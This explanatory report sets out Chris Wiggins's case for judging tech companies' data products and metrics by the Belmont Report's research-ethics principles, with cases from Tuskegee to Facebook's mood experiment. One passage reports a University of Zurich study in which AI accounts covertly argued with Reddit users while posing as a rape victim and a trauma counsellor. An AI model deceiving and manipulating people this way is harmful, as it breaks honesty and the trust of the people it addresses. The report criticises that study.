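# Chris Wiggins on applying the Belmont Report's research ethics to technology companies

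## The Belmont Report and Wiggins's argument

The Belmont Report is a US government statement of ethical principles for research on people. A national commission wrote it in the 1970s, and the government published it in 1979. Chris Wiggins, an applied mathematician at Columbia University and for more than a decade chief data scientist of The New York Times, has argued since 2017 that technology companies should use its principles too. His argument concerns data products, such as recommendation feeds and chatbots, whose behaviour comes from algorithms trained on data. Companies usually steer these products by metrics such as how long people keep watching. Wiggins wants companies to state ethical principles first and judge the metrics by them.

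### From Tuskegee to the Belmont Report

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study enrolled 600 men, 399 with the disease and 201 without. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them medical examinations, meals and burial insurance in exchange for taking part. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice and was becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it to the men.

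They also kept the men from getting treatment elsewhere. According to the *Historical appendix* of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik's textbook on social research, the team secured draft deferments for the men during the Second World War because the armed forces would have treated them. The study was not secret within medicine, and 15 reports of it appeared in the medical literature. After Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, pressed for an end to the study, the service convened an ethical review in 1969. The reviewers recommended continuing the study without treating the men. They judged the men too old and too poorly educated to give consent, and proposed that local medical officials consent for them.

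Buxtun eventually took the story to a journalist, and the Associated Press published it in 1972. A new advisory panel called the study "ethically unjustified", and that November, 40 years after it began, the government announced its end. Wiggins told Hendrix (2023), in *A History of Data from the Age of Reason to the Age of Algorithms*, that the study was deeply racist, scientifically useless and funded by taxpayers, and that these facts together forced Congress to define research ethics. The panel judged the science a little less harshly, calling the results disproportionately meagre for the known risks.

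Congress responded with the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974 and set up a national commission to protect people who take part in medical and behavioural studies. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, a professor of Christian ethics and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. According to the official text, in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, the principles came from four days of discussion in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center and from monthly meetings over nearly four years.

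Wiggins has given two different dates for the Belmont Report. In *Ethics, Data, and Product* (Wiggins, 2017) he gave 1974, the year of the Act. In the Hendrix interview he said 1978, which has some basis because the commission's own printing, *The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1978), is dated 30 September 1978. The government published the text in the Federal Register on 18 April 1979 (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Belmont Report*, 1979). Unlike most of the commission's other reports, it had no list of administrative measures. The commission instead asked the department to adopt the whole document as a statement of policy.

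### The three principles and their practices

Codes of research ethics already existed when the commission wrote its principles. The best known, the Nuremberg Code of 1947, set standards for judging the doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Such codes consisted of rules, and the commissioners observed that rules often fail in complex situations, conflict with one another and are hard to interpret. They wrote broader principles to give people a basis for writing, criticising and interpreting rules. They settled on three principles and tied each to a practice.

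Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers put this into practice through informed consent. They must give people enough information, make sure they understand it, and leave them free of coercion and undue influence, none of which happened in the Tuskegee study.

Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits to do the most good. The commissioners treated it as an obligation, although the word often suggests optional kindness. Investigators and reviewers apply it by assessing risks and benefits. They consider how likely and how severe each harm would be, including psychological, legal, social and economic harms as well as physical ones, and compare the result with the expected benefits. Risks to the research subject normally carry special weight against benefits to everyone else. The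 commissioners thought quantitative techniques would rarely be available, but they still asked for a systematic and non-arbitrary analysis.

Justice means fairness in who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. The commissioners wrote that in the 19th and early 20th centuries, most research subjects were poor ward patients, while the improved care went mostly to private patients. They named Tuskegee here too, because its researchers used disadvantaged rural Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them. In practice, justice governs how researchers select subjects. A reviewer asks whether they chose a group for reasons related to the problem under study or because its members were available and easy to manipulate.

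The commissioners did not rank the principles, and they admitted that the three would not settle every dispute. Even a single principle can support conflicting conclusions. Respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for research, but it also gives a reason to protect them from being asked, since prison conditions may subtly coerce them into agreeing. This approach, which philosophers call principlism, involves reasoning about cases by balancing a few broad principles that have no fixed order.

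### How review boards turn principles into rules

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts, chiefly at universities and hospitals. IRBs predate the Belmont Report, since the 1979 notice listed their members among its intended readers. They enforce federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Bit by Bit uses consent to show the difference between the two documents. The Belmont Report gives the philosophical case for informed consent and its broad characteristics, whereas the Common Rule lists eight required and six optional elements that a board can check a consent form for.

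By law, the Common Rule governs almost all research that the US government funds, and many universities that receive such funds apply it to all their research. It does not automatically apply to a company that takes no federal research funding. Wiggins wrote of Facebook and Google in 2017 that the academic system "holds no teeth when it comes to private enterprise". Some industries have strict rules of their own, and he makes an exception for pharmaceuticals.

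Besides money, the Belmont Report's scope is an obstacle to applying it to technology companies. The commissioners confined their principles to research, which they defined as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. They distinguished it from practice, such as a doctor's ordinary treatment of a patient, which aims solely at that patient's well-being. A feed that engineers adjust to raise revenue fits neither definition well. In a footnote, the commissioners also declined to make policy on social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body. Wiggins is therefore extending the three Belmont principles beyond the scope the commissioners set, and a company could comply with every existing rule while ignoring all of them.

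### KPIs and OKRs

A company's targets largely determine how its data products behave. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that a product team tries to raise or lower, such as watch time. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, told the Guardian in 2018 that watch time was the priority for YouTube's recommendation engine and that everything else counted as a distraction. Wiggins quotes him at the start of an essay for Columbia University's Data Science Institute, *Ethical Principles, OKRs, and KPIs* (2018), which also explains where such numbers come from. Executives want revenue or profit. Product managers translate that into a goal for the product, such as more monthly active users, and then into something measurable for each user, such as time spent in the application or the probability of a click. Engineers then train a model on the logged behaviour of millions of people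 to improve that figure.

Objectives and key results (OKRs) are a team's stated goals, each with measurable results, and are broader than a single KPI. Andy Grove, an engineer turned chief executive, introduced the method, and Google popularised it. Wiggins gives the example of distilling a company's ethical strategy into five principles and publishing them online before the third quarter. The objective is a clear ethical strategy, and the key result, which anyone can check, is publication by the deadline.

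Both depend on proxies, which are measurable substitutes for goals that are hard to measure. Watch time, for example, might stand in for how much people value a video, but it also rises when someone cannot stop watching.

### Wiggins and the texts

Wiggins earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton and taught at New York University before joining Columbia, according to PyData's *Chris Wiggins*. He spent a sabbatical in 2013 at The New York Times, where he introduced data science and built a team for it (INFORMS, 2021), and he became the paper's chief data scientist in January 2014. In April 2026 he moved to CNN as head of machine learning and AI science, a new post. He now also advises Columbia College's dean on AI strategy, according to the college's *Chris Wiggins CC’93 Lends His Expertise as AI Adviser*. Since 2017 he has taught a course at Columbia on the history and ethics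 of data with the historian Matthew Jones, and much of his argument comes from that course.

Wiggins wrote the first version, the essay of 7 December 2017, in response to the news that Facebook would not bring its suicide alert tool to the European Union. He wrote that companies should not settle for maximising KPIs regardless of the effects on society and individual dignity. But he doubted that anyone could turn the Belmont principles into working rules for companies as universities had done. He looked instead to regulation, and to the scarcity of what companies need, including users and data scientists, to restrain them. In the 2018 essay, he is more hopeful about what a company can do for itself and offers a four-step procedure for checking metrics against principles.

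Both lines of thought appear together in *A Conversation about Tech Ethics with the New York Times Chief Data Scientist* (Thomas and Wiggins, 2019), which fast.ai published on 4 March. Rachel Thomas summarised the interview, so some of the wording is hers. The article divides the influences on companies into external and internal forces, and describes the Belmont principles as "stress-tested" by almost 40 years of use.

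Later in 2019 Wiggins gave a seminar at Berkeley on the history and ethics of data. Florida, in *DSI's Chris Wiggins Discusses the History and Ethics of Data*, records that he also gave the talk at Princeton and at Facebook, one of the companies he had criticised. Spencer (2019) gives the fullest account of the Berkeley seminar in *Data Ethics*, a post on a software vendor's blog. Wiggins commented on the post before it was published. At Berkeley he recommended that companies adapt the Belmont principles to present uses of data.

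In 2022, Wiggins published the textbook *Data Science in Context* with three computer scientists, Alfred Spector, Peter Norvig and Jeannette Wing. Chapter 3, *A Framework for Ethical Considerations*, introduces ethical principles for data science. Chapter 7, *A Principlist Approach to Ethical Considerations*, applies the Belmont principles and presents them as a shared framework and vocabulary for teams facing hard questions. The book presents the views of all four, but in MIT EECS's *Big Data, Bigger Ideas*, Spector called Wiggins "the major contributor" of the sections on Belmont and applied ethics.

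The four also discussed the book with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Wing said that she and Wiggins in particular had wanted to cover ethics explicitly, and that the Belmont principles had stood up "pretty well so far". Wiggins described the principles as an attempt at a US government specification for ethics that would give people judging a case in good faith at least a common vocabulary.

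*How Data Happened*, which Wiggins and Jones published in March 2023, has a chapter on the battle for data ethics. Wiggins told Hendrix that it opens with two quotations, one from a lawyer who wants to strangle ethics whenever technology companies bring it up, and the other the Belmont Report's sentence naming its three principles. Together they show the range of ways "ethics" is used, from a word that powerful people can define as they please to one that a government has defined in writing. Jones was more reserved about the IRB process. He said it gives the principles force, but that he and Wiggins do not necessarily call it the right approach.

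### The argument in five premises

The following is a reconstruction from these texts. The numbering and most of the wording are not Wiggins's.

1. Data products affect people in ways that research ethics exists to judge. Wiggins supports this mainly with cases. He and Jones opened their 2017 course with Facebook's contagion experiment, published in 2014, in which the company's researchers manipulated users' moods.

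2. The Belmont principles are a tested vocabulary for judging those effects. The testing took place in academic and medical research, so their fitness for products needs its own evidence.

3. Metrics are only proxies. In the essay for Columbia University's Data Science Institute Wiggins calls all KPIs "wrong" in this sense, including the useful ones, and warns that a KPI which advances a principle at first may soon come to thwart it.

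4. So principles should come first, and metrics should answer to them. He puts it most bluntly in the same essay: "Your KPIs can't conflict with your principles if you don't have principles."

5. Companies will do this only if leaders and outside forces make them. Thomas and Wiggins have ethical design starting at the top of the company, and the 2017 essay supplies the outside forces. The word "only" is an inference from his view that existing research rules leave private companies unconstrained.

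## The three principles restated for data products

The first two premises depend on how well the Belmont principles suit data products. Wiggins proposed an amendment to each principle at Berkeley in 2019, and he had added two more in 2018.

### Respect for persons

The commissioners wanted people to understand what they were agreeing to. *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry Research Ethics* (2016) sets out their requirements. Researchers had to explain the procedures, purposes, risks and expected benefits, invite questions, and tell people they could withdraw at any time. They could not rush the explanation or present it in a disorganised way. In some cases they might have to test people on it, and few users of a social network could pass such a test on its terms of service.

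According to Spencer, Wiggins called informed consent "a murky concept" for private companies because people get free services in exchange for constant surveillance. He would treat consent as one part of autonomy and ask more broadly whether users get the chance to decide for themselves how their data is used.

Longer privacy notices would not solve the problem, because of what Salganik calls a "transparency paradox" in Bit by Bit. Most people can't follow a full account of how researchers handle data, while a readable one may leave out important details. A doctor can explain those details to a patient in person, but nobody can do that with a million users. Salganik adds that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for respect for persons, which supports Wiggins's move to the wider question.

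Facebook's emotional contagion experiment is a hard case for this principle. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether friends' emotions on Facebook affect people's own. For one week in January 2012, they altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the person's user ID, but stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then used software to count the emotional words in everyone's status updates.

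The effects were real but tiny. Per ten thousand words, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words than the control group. People who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones. The largest of these differences was 0.02 standard deviations. The change in total writing was larger, with people who saw fewer positive posts writing 3.3% fewer words. Counts of positive and negative words are only a proxy for mood, although the researchers noted that they correlate with how people report feeling.

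The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. After publication, Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in an Editorial Expression of Concern that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting users opt out.

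Thomas and Wiggins mention the experiment only briefly, so applying Wiggins's question to it is an inference. The answer is clearly no, because the users did not know there was anything to decide. But the question is about the use of data, and the more serious intrusion was hiding friends' posts to see how people would react. The wording in a textbook co-author's column in Communications of the ACM fits this case better, because it includes freedom from "undue manipulation" in respect for persons. The experiment also raises the older duty to protect people who are less able to decide for themselves. The researchers reported only one selection condition, viewing Facebook in English, and described no step to exclude people with depression.

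### Beneficence

The Belmont Report gives two rules of beneficence, "do not harm" and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms" (quoted in *Worse Than Spam*, a 2017 paper on surveying software developers). Wiggins's 2018 list included only the first, along with assessing risk. At Berkeley he adopted the report's second rule because, as Spencer quotes him, one "can do no harm by never talking to you". If avoiding harm were the only duty, the most ethical company would be one with no users.

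Driverless cars show why the second rule matters. Spector told Communications of the ACM that road accidents kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, and that driverless cars will probably never be safe in all circumstances. If society demands perfection, he said, it may never deploy the technology. Norvig added that people tolerate those road deaths while expecting almost none from air travel, and doubted that this was rational.

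Suppose driverless cars would kill 30,000 people a year and human drivers 40,000 (both figures are invented). A strict rule against harm would forbid driverless cars, while a rule of maximizing benefit would favour them. But comparing totals leaves out who would be killed. Some of the 30,000 would be people whom a human driver would not have hit, including pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with the cars.

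The amendment also does not specify whose benefit counts. A company that counts its own revenue, or the convenience of its other users, as a benefit could justify a good deal of harm to a few people. To stay close to the Belmont Report, Wiggins's version would also have to give special weight to the subject's risks, as the commissioners did.

### Justice

For the commissioners, justice mostly concerned which people researchers chose to study. Companies rarely choose their users that way, and Wiggins turns the principle into a test of the whole system. He recommends asking whether the system is fair, not just legal. According to Spencer, he considers a system fair if a person would gladly take the place of any participant or stakeholder in it. The test resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they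 will have in it.

Wiggins uses the example of ride-hailing and asks whether the passenger, the driver and the company are all equally happy with the arrangement. He offers this question as a framework for auditing a system and designing its algorithms. The figures that follow are invented to show how such an audit might go.

A company has 100 drivers on the road, who complete 200 rides an hour. Drivers get $10 a ride and the company keeps $4, so each driver earns $20 an hour and the company earns $800. To shorten waiting times, the company recruits 50 more drivers. Passengers now wait less and take 225 rides an hour, so the company earns $900. But each driver completes only 1.5 rides an hour and earns $15.

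| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Longer wait | Shorter wait |
| Driver | $20 an hour | $15 an hour |
| Company | $800 an hour | $900 an hour |

All of this may be legal, and the waiting-time metric has improved. Someone who might turn out to be the driver would still object, because the shorter wait depends on drivers waiting without pay. The company could answer the objection by capping the number of drivers or paying them for waiting.

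The test is less clear about how far the company must go. Being content to be any of the three stakeholders is a weaker requirement than all three being equally happy, and equal happiness is hard to define between a person and a corporation. The result also depends on who counts as a stakeholder. Cyclists and bus passengers have an interest in how many cars are on the road, but the example leaves them out.

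### Law, public interest and security

In the 2018 essay for Columbia University's Data Science Institute, Wiggins listed five principles. The fourth, respect for law and public interest, comes from the Menlo Report, a US government framework for research on information and communication technology. According to Bit by Bit, the Department of Homeland Security set up a commission in 2010 to write the report because computer security researchers had committed ethical failures and the Belmont Report was hard to apply to digital research. Wiggins includes legal due diligence, transparency in methods and results, and accountability under this fourth principle.

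*Human participants in AI research* (2023) also starts from the three Belmont principles, though it renames the first "autonomy". Because corporations have such a large role in AI research, it adds a fourth principle, accountability, which is the one that matters most for companies.

Wiggins's fifth principle, security, covers information security and what he calls cognitive security, which means protecting people's thinking from manipulation. He worried that open platforms become vulnerable to exploitation as they grow more complex. A company can respect its users' choices and still leave them exposed to somebody else's propaganda. The other four principles do not directly address that problem.

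He did not insist on the longer list. In the later interview with Communications of the ACM he set out only the original three.

### When the principles conflict

Thomas and Wiggins point out that people can use beneficence to argue that the ends justify the means, and respect for persons to argue that the means justify the ends. Both sides of a debate over the Facebook experiment could correctly use the Belmont principles. A defender could say that knowledge about social media and mood helps everybody, and a critic could reply that no such knowledge excuses secret manipulation.

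Spector gave Communications of the ACM an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Vaccinating a young child might benefit the child only modestly, and the child may be too young to consent, so respect for persons counts against it. But fewer infectious children could mean fewer deaths among grandparents, and Spector thought beneficence "might win the day", though he did not say how many deaths vaccination would have to prevent. He said that weighing the principles explicitly in this way leads to better and more transparent decisions.

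The main objection to principlism is that it names the considerations but has no procedure for settling conflicts between them. The Communications of the ACM column concedes that identifying trade-offs "does not specify how to balance competing goals". Its author proposes bringing in other disciplines. With targeted advertising, for instance, the Belmont principles raise questions about opting in, manipulation and who bears the harm, but economics is needed to see how much of the web depends on the revenue. This adds more considerations but still doesn't provide a way to weigh them against each other.

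Wiggins replies that the principles give people judging in good faith a common vocabulary. In the public summary of their chapter on principlism, Spector and colleagues go a little further, writing that principles should "capture, rather than ignore, the tensions" in hard questions. On this view, a formula that always gave an answer would leave out those tensions. Wiggins also told Communications of the ACM that software engineers already work this way, since they regularly debate design principles and change them.

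Norvig said that general principles cannot settle how privacy applies to surveillance cameras, and that the field also needs case law, in the form of specific uses that people have approved or rejected. Wiggins had made a similar comparison in 2019, noting that Americans have spent centuries working out what the Bill of Rights means in practice.

Norvig's proposal is the best answer to the objection, but it requires companies to publish their reasons and follow earlier decisions as courts do, which they mostly don't. When a product team decides a hard case in a private meeting, the next team has no precedent to follow, and neither does any other company. A shared vocabulary also does little if a team isn't acting in good faith, because the team can always pick the principle that favours the launch.

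Bit by Bit also cites a 1995 argument by Holm that the principles of biomedical ethics are too American. This is a bigger problem for a company with users in a hundred countries than it was for a US commission writing about US research.

### Research and ordinary practice

The Belmont Report exempts ordinary practice, so companies can avoid its requirements by saying that adjusting a feed is ordinary practice. The Facebook experiment shows how important this classification can be. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked, has an IRB, but according to Verma it decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

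Salganik describes academics who deliberately exploit the gap by having company partners collect the data and remove the names, so that the academics can analyse it without review. Most work on AI also falls outside IRB review. *ESR* (2021), a proposal for reviewing the risks of AI research to society, explains that IRBs cover research about people. They generally do not treat research on an algorithm as human subjects research, even when the algorithm could affect a great many people.

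Bit by Bit refers readers to Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford and to danah boyd, who all study technology and society, for the problems this boundary causes. Salganik himself drops the distinction because he thinks the principles apply in both settings.

Wiggins presents his extension of the Belmont principles to data products as an opinion, but there is a good argument for it in the commissioners' own definition of practice. They could leave doctors more freedom because they defined practice as serving only the patient. A feed that engineers tune for revenue does not serve only its users, so the reason for the exemption does not apply. Wiggins's extension seems right on this point, although it greatly increases the number of decisions that need review.

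### Experiments and untested launches

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, worries instead about holding A/B tests to a stricter standard than launches. Companies constantly run these tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. A company that wants to avoid criticism can skip the test, give everybody the new version, and learn nothing about its effects.

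In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for this double standard across 16 studies, nine domains and 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that he put up posters, others that he issued badges, and others that he ran an experiment comparing the two. People often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of the experiment. Meyer told Nautilus, in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that without experiments, policies rest on the intuitions of whoever happens to become chief executive.

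Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute the finding in *Experimentation Aversion*, using desserts as an example. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to an experiment that hands out both at random. Nobody in this example dislikes experiments, so the experiment should be compared with the policy each person likes least.

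Each participant in the original studies had rated only one policy, so the critics estimated the missing ratings by pairing participants. For seven of the nine scenarios the aversion to experiments disappeared, with the experiments scoring 3.48 on average and the less acceptable policy 3.44. The critics objected to the other two scenarios on different grounds. In the hospital scenario, for example, only the director who runs the experiment knows of two ways to save lives and withholds one from some patients.

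Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer (2020) responded with five preregistered studies in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment, and stood by their conclusion. Another team repeated the work and called experiment aversion neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team's one direct replication had reproduced the effect perfectly.

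The outcome of this dispute matters less to Wiggins's argument than it may seem. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to the Facebook experiment because of what Facebook did to them, and would have objected to the same thing as a policy. If so, companies should judge the policy, as Wiggins asks them to do. If Meyer is right, companies will face pressure to stop testing, and they need a standard that treats tests and launches alike. Wiggins's procedure does this because it begins before a company optimizes a metric, whether or not anyone calls the work an experiment. The danger is that companies will copy the IRB system too closely and review only their tests.

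### Training data and AI persuasion

In February 2024, Kristen Greene and four colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proposal to apply the Belmont principles to the data that developers use to train AI. The proposal was their own work, not official guidance. Developers often take training data from the web, and the people it came from may never have agreed to that use, which the researchers see as a violation of respect for persons. Beneficence would mean designing studies to minimise risk to those people.

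Of the three principles, justice changes the most. The commissioners worried about researchers wrongly including people, as at Tuskegee. Greene and her colleagues worry more about leaving people out, since face recognition trained mainly on one demographic group is worse at telling members of other groups apart. The two concerns conflict here because the obvious way to include more people is to collect more of their data, and many of them have not consented.

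The proposal has no force outside government research. Greene said that private companies have a choice, and that her team was advocating "thoughtfulness", not more regulation. NIST planned to look at its own consent procedures. In slides from September 2024, Andrews, one of Greene's co-authors, listed a study of whether people understand the information sheet for one of the agency's AI evaluations. Checking understanding is practical with volunteers in a test, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it with everyone whose writing is on the web.

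A University of Zurich experiment raised the issue of consent more sharply. Its researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

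The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

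The university's ethics commission had the same priorities. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, because it judged the insights important and the risks "minimal". This is the use of beneficence that Wiggins had warned about. The study had gone through ethical review, so this was not a case of a company avoiding the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

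*Point of view*, an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, gives conditions for doing research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth it. Researchers must then tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. When they study a community, they also need the agreement of whoever runs it. The Zurich team did not ask the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. There was probably also another method. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's users, although that could not show whether a live reader would change their mind.

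Some of the damage was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Bit by Bit calls this a harm to context and illustrates it with a twentieth-century study in which University of Chicago researchers secretly recorded six jury deliberations in Wichita. The judges and lawyers had approved the recordings, and critics worried less about harm to the jurors than about whether future juries would speak freely. Congress then banned such recording. The three principles can cover this kind of harm, but only if reviewers weigh risks to the community as well as to its members.

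Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the researchers apologised and said they would not publish the results. The university told Research Live that its ethics committee intended to review such work more strictly and coordinate with the communities concerned (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

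## Judging company metrics by principles

An ethics board can review an experiment once, before it starts, but a recommendation feed is harder to review because engineers keep retraining it to raise some metric. In his 2018 essay for Columbia University's Data Science Institute, Wiggins therefore proposes judging the metric itself. He did not write the numerical example below or apply his argument to the later cases from Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI. This report infers both from his essay.

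### From principles to KPIs

Wiggins wants a company to begin with principles, set its goals by them, turn the goals into OKRs, and turn the OKRs into KPIs. He compares this to the way laws and standards follow from legal principles, citing the legal theorist Lawrence Solum. To take an example that is not his, the principle might be that drivers should not endanger other people, the standard that they drive with reasonable care, and the rule that they stay under 50 kilometres an hour. The rule is the easiest of the three for the police to check, but a driver who obeys it in thick fog may still be dangerous. Similarly, a KPI is easier to check than the principle behind it, but a company that meets the KPI may still violate the principle.

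The principles also need the right level of detail. Thomas and Wiggins consider "don't be evil" too broad to mean anything, while very detailed principles turn into rules that change with the context.

A company might apply beneficence to its feed by setting a goal that people be better off for using it. The OKR could then be to reduce the time that users regret spending on the feed by the end of the quarter, and the KPI could be the share of surveyed users who say they regret the time they spent.

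Few real KPIs could be derived from ethical principles, since no such principle implies that a company should have more monthly users. Wiggins seems to allow for this when he writes that KPIs may derive from principles or from company goals, or "ideally both". His four-step procedure requires only that a company check whether each KPI fits its principles. This weaker requirement is easier to defend. Courts similarly check that a law is consistent with the constitution, without requiring that it follow from it.

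### Connecting people and watch time

The first of two targets the essay criticises comes from a 2016 memo by Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, who wrote that anything that helps Facebook connect more people more often is "de facto good". Wiggins points out that the memo treats connecting people as the goal itself, not as a proxy for the share price, a mission or an ethical principle. A company that thinks this way has nothing to check its metric against, so it can't tell when the metric has gone wrong.

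The memo is weaker evidence about how Facebook worked. In BuzzFeed News' *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said most people at the company had disagreed with it and that connecting people "isn't enough by itself". AP's *Facebook exec disavows his own provocative memo* reports that Bosworth disowned it too, saying he had written it to provoke debate.

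The second target, YouTube's watch time, was a proxy. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, quotes a Google blog post that treated more viewing as a sign of happier viewers. Watch time improved on an earlier proxy, clicks. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, explains in *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021) that people clicked on videos with misleading titles and then stopped watching, so YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. According to Chaslot, the new metric favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube.

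Wiggins explains such failures with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, but FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces this wording to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on British universities. Before anyone optimizes watch time, a long viewing usually means a good video, since people turn off bad ones. Engineers then train a system to increase watch time by any available means, some of which have nothing to do with quality. The more they succeed, the less reliable long viewings become as a sign of quality. Thomas argues that AI makes the problem worse because it optimizes metrics so efficiently.

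Spector gave Communications of the ACM an example from his time at Google. Some people there thought the company could work out how happy a population was from what people searched for. The score would have been so influential that Google would have had to explain the calculation publicly, and people could then have manipulated the score. Google dropped the idea.

A proxy can also be wrong before anyone makes it a target. Thomas describes researchers who searched medical records for the best predictors of stroke and found that they included colonoscopies and benign breast lumps. The records showed only who had seen a doctor and been diagnosed with a stroke, not everyone who had had one, so the model mostly identified people who use a lot of health care.

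Wiggins's remedy comes from the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in 1962 that "an approximate answer to the right question," which is often vague, is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one, which people can always make precise. YouTube can measure to the second how long someone watched, but the better question is whether they spent the evening well, and any answer to that will be rough. Wiggins concedes that engineers and product owners find it frustrating to change a KPI for such reasons.

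### The four steps

Wiggins ends the essay with a procedure:

1. Define the principles in advance. He suggests the five he lists in the essay.
2. Before optimizing a KPI, consider how it would or would not fit the principles. Write this down and share it, at least within the company.
3. Monitor users' experience by numbers and by qualitative research. Look for conflicts with the principles even if the KPI is improving.
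4. Rethink the KPIs in the light of what you find, and repeat.

The written record in the second step may be the most useful part, because a team can't easily switch principles later if colleagues have read its original reasoning.

The third step includes interviews and open-ended surveys because nobody can list in advance everything that users will experience, so a company can't know beforehand what to measure. Engineers also can't rely only on trying the product themselves, which they call "dogfooding", because many users have different interests and values from theirs. Thomas and Wiggins say most major technology companies have neglected this work, especially monitoring bad experiences. They see the use of contractors to moderate content as a sign of how little priority it gets.

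A further reason, Norvig told Communications of the ACM, is that a company may have data on millions of clicks but none on how people will behave after it acts on that data, because spammers and ordinary users both change their strategies in response. Wiggins gave the example of a video game whose makers might not foresee that people would come to consider it addictive for young children, but could still notice this after the launch and redesign the game to limit long sessions.

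Interviews reach few people, and a manager can easily dismiss them as anecdotes. They work best for discovering a problem, which a survey can then measure across all users. Wiggins suggests a way for the company to use the resulting number.

### Optimizing one KPI while constraining another

He suggests that engineers optimize the original KPI while constraining another that comes from user research. His example of the second is exposure to a diversity of information or opinion. He doesn't write it as a formula, but the standard form for a harm is:

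maximize K subject to H ≤ c

K is the original KPI, H is a measure of harm, and c is the most harm the company will accept. For something good, such as diversity, the company would set a minimum instead.

In the following invented example, a company can choose between three settings for its feed. K is the average daily use, and H is the share of users who regret the time they spent.

| Setting | Daily use (K) | Users with regrets (H) |
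|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | 30% |
| B | 57 minutes | 18% |
| C | 50 minutes | 12% |

A company that only wants to maximize use picks A. A limit of 20% rules out A, so the company picks B, which has more use than C. Moving from A to B reduces use by three minutes a day per user and regret by 12 percentage points. Moving from B to C would reduce use by another seven minutes and regret by another six points. The formula doesn't determine whether that is worth it, because the company makes the ethical decision when it chooses the limit, c. With a limit of 15%, it would pick C.

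The company could instead combine the two numbers into one score, for example by subtracting half a minute for each percentage point of regret. A would score 45, B 48 and C 44, so B again scores highest. But if engineers found a setting D with 80 minutes of use and 35% regret, it would score 62.5, the highest of the four, even though more people would regret their time than under A. Enough extra use can outweigh any amount of regret in a combined score, which a limit on regret would prevent.

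The limit still applies only to the average. Suppose that 10% of B's users are minors, 45% of whom regret their time on it, and the other 90% are adults, 15% of whom do. The average is 0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 15% = 18%, so B passes. Yet the rate of regret is three times as high among minors as among adults, a disparity that applying the principle of justice should reveal. Respect for persons also entitles minors to extra protection.

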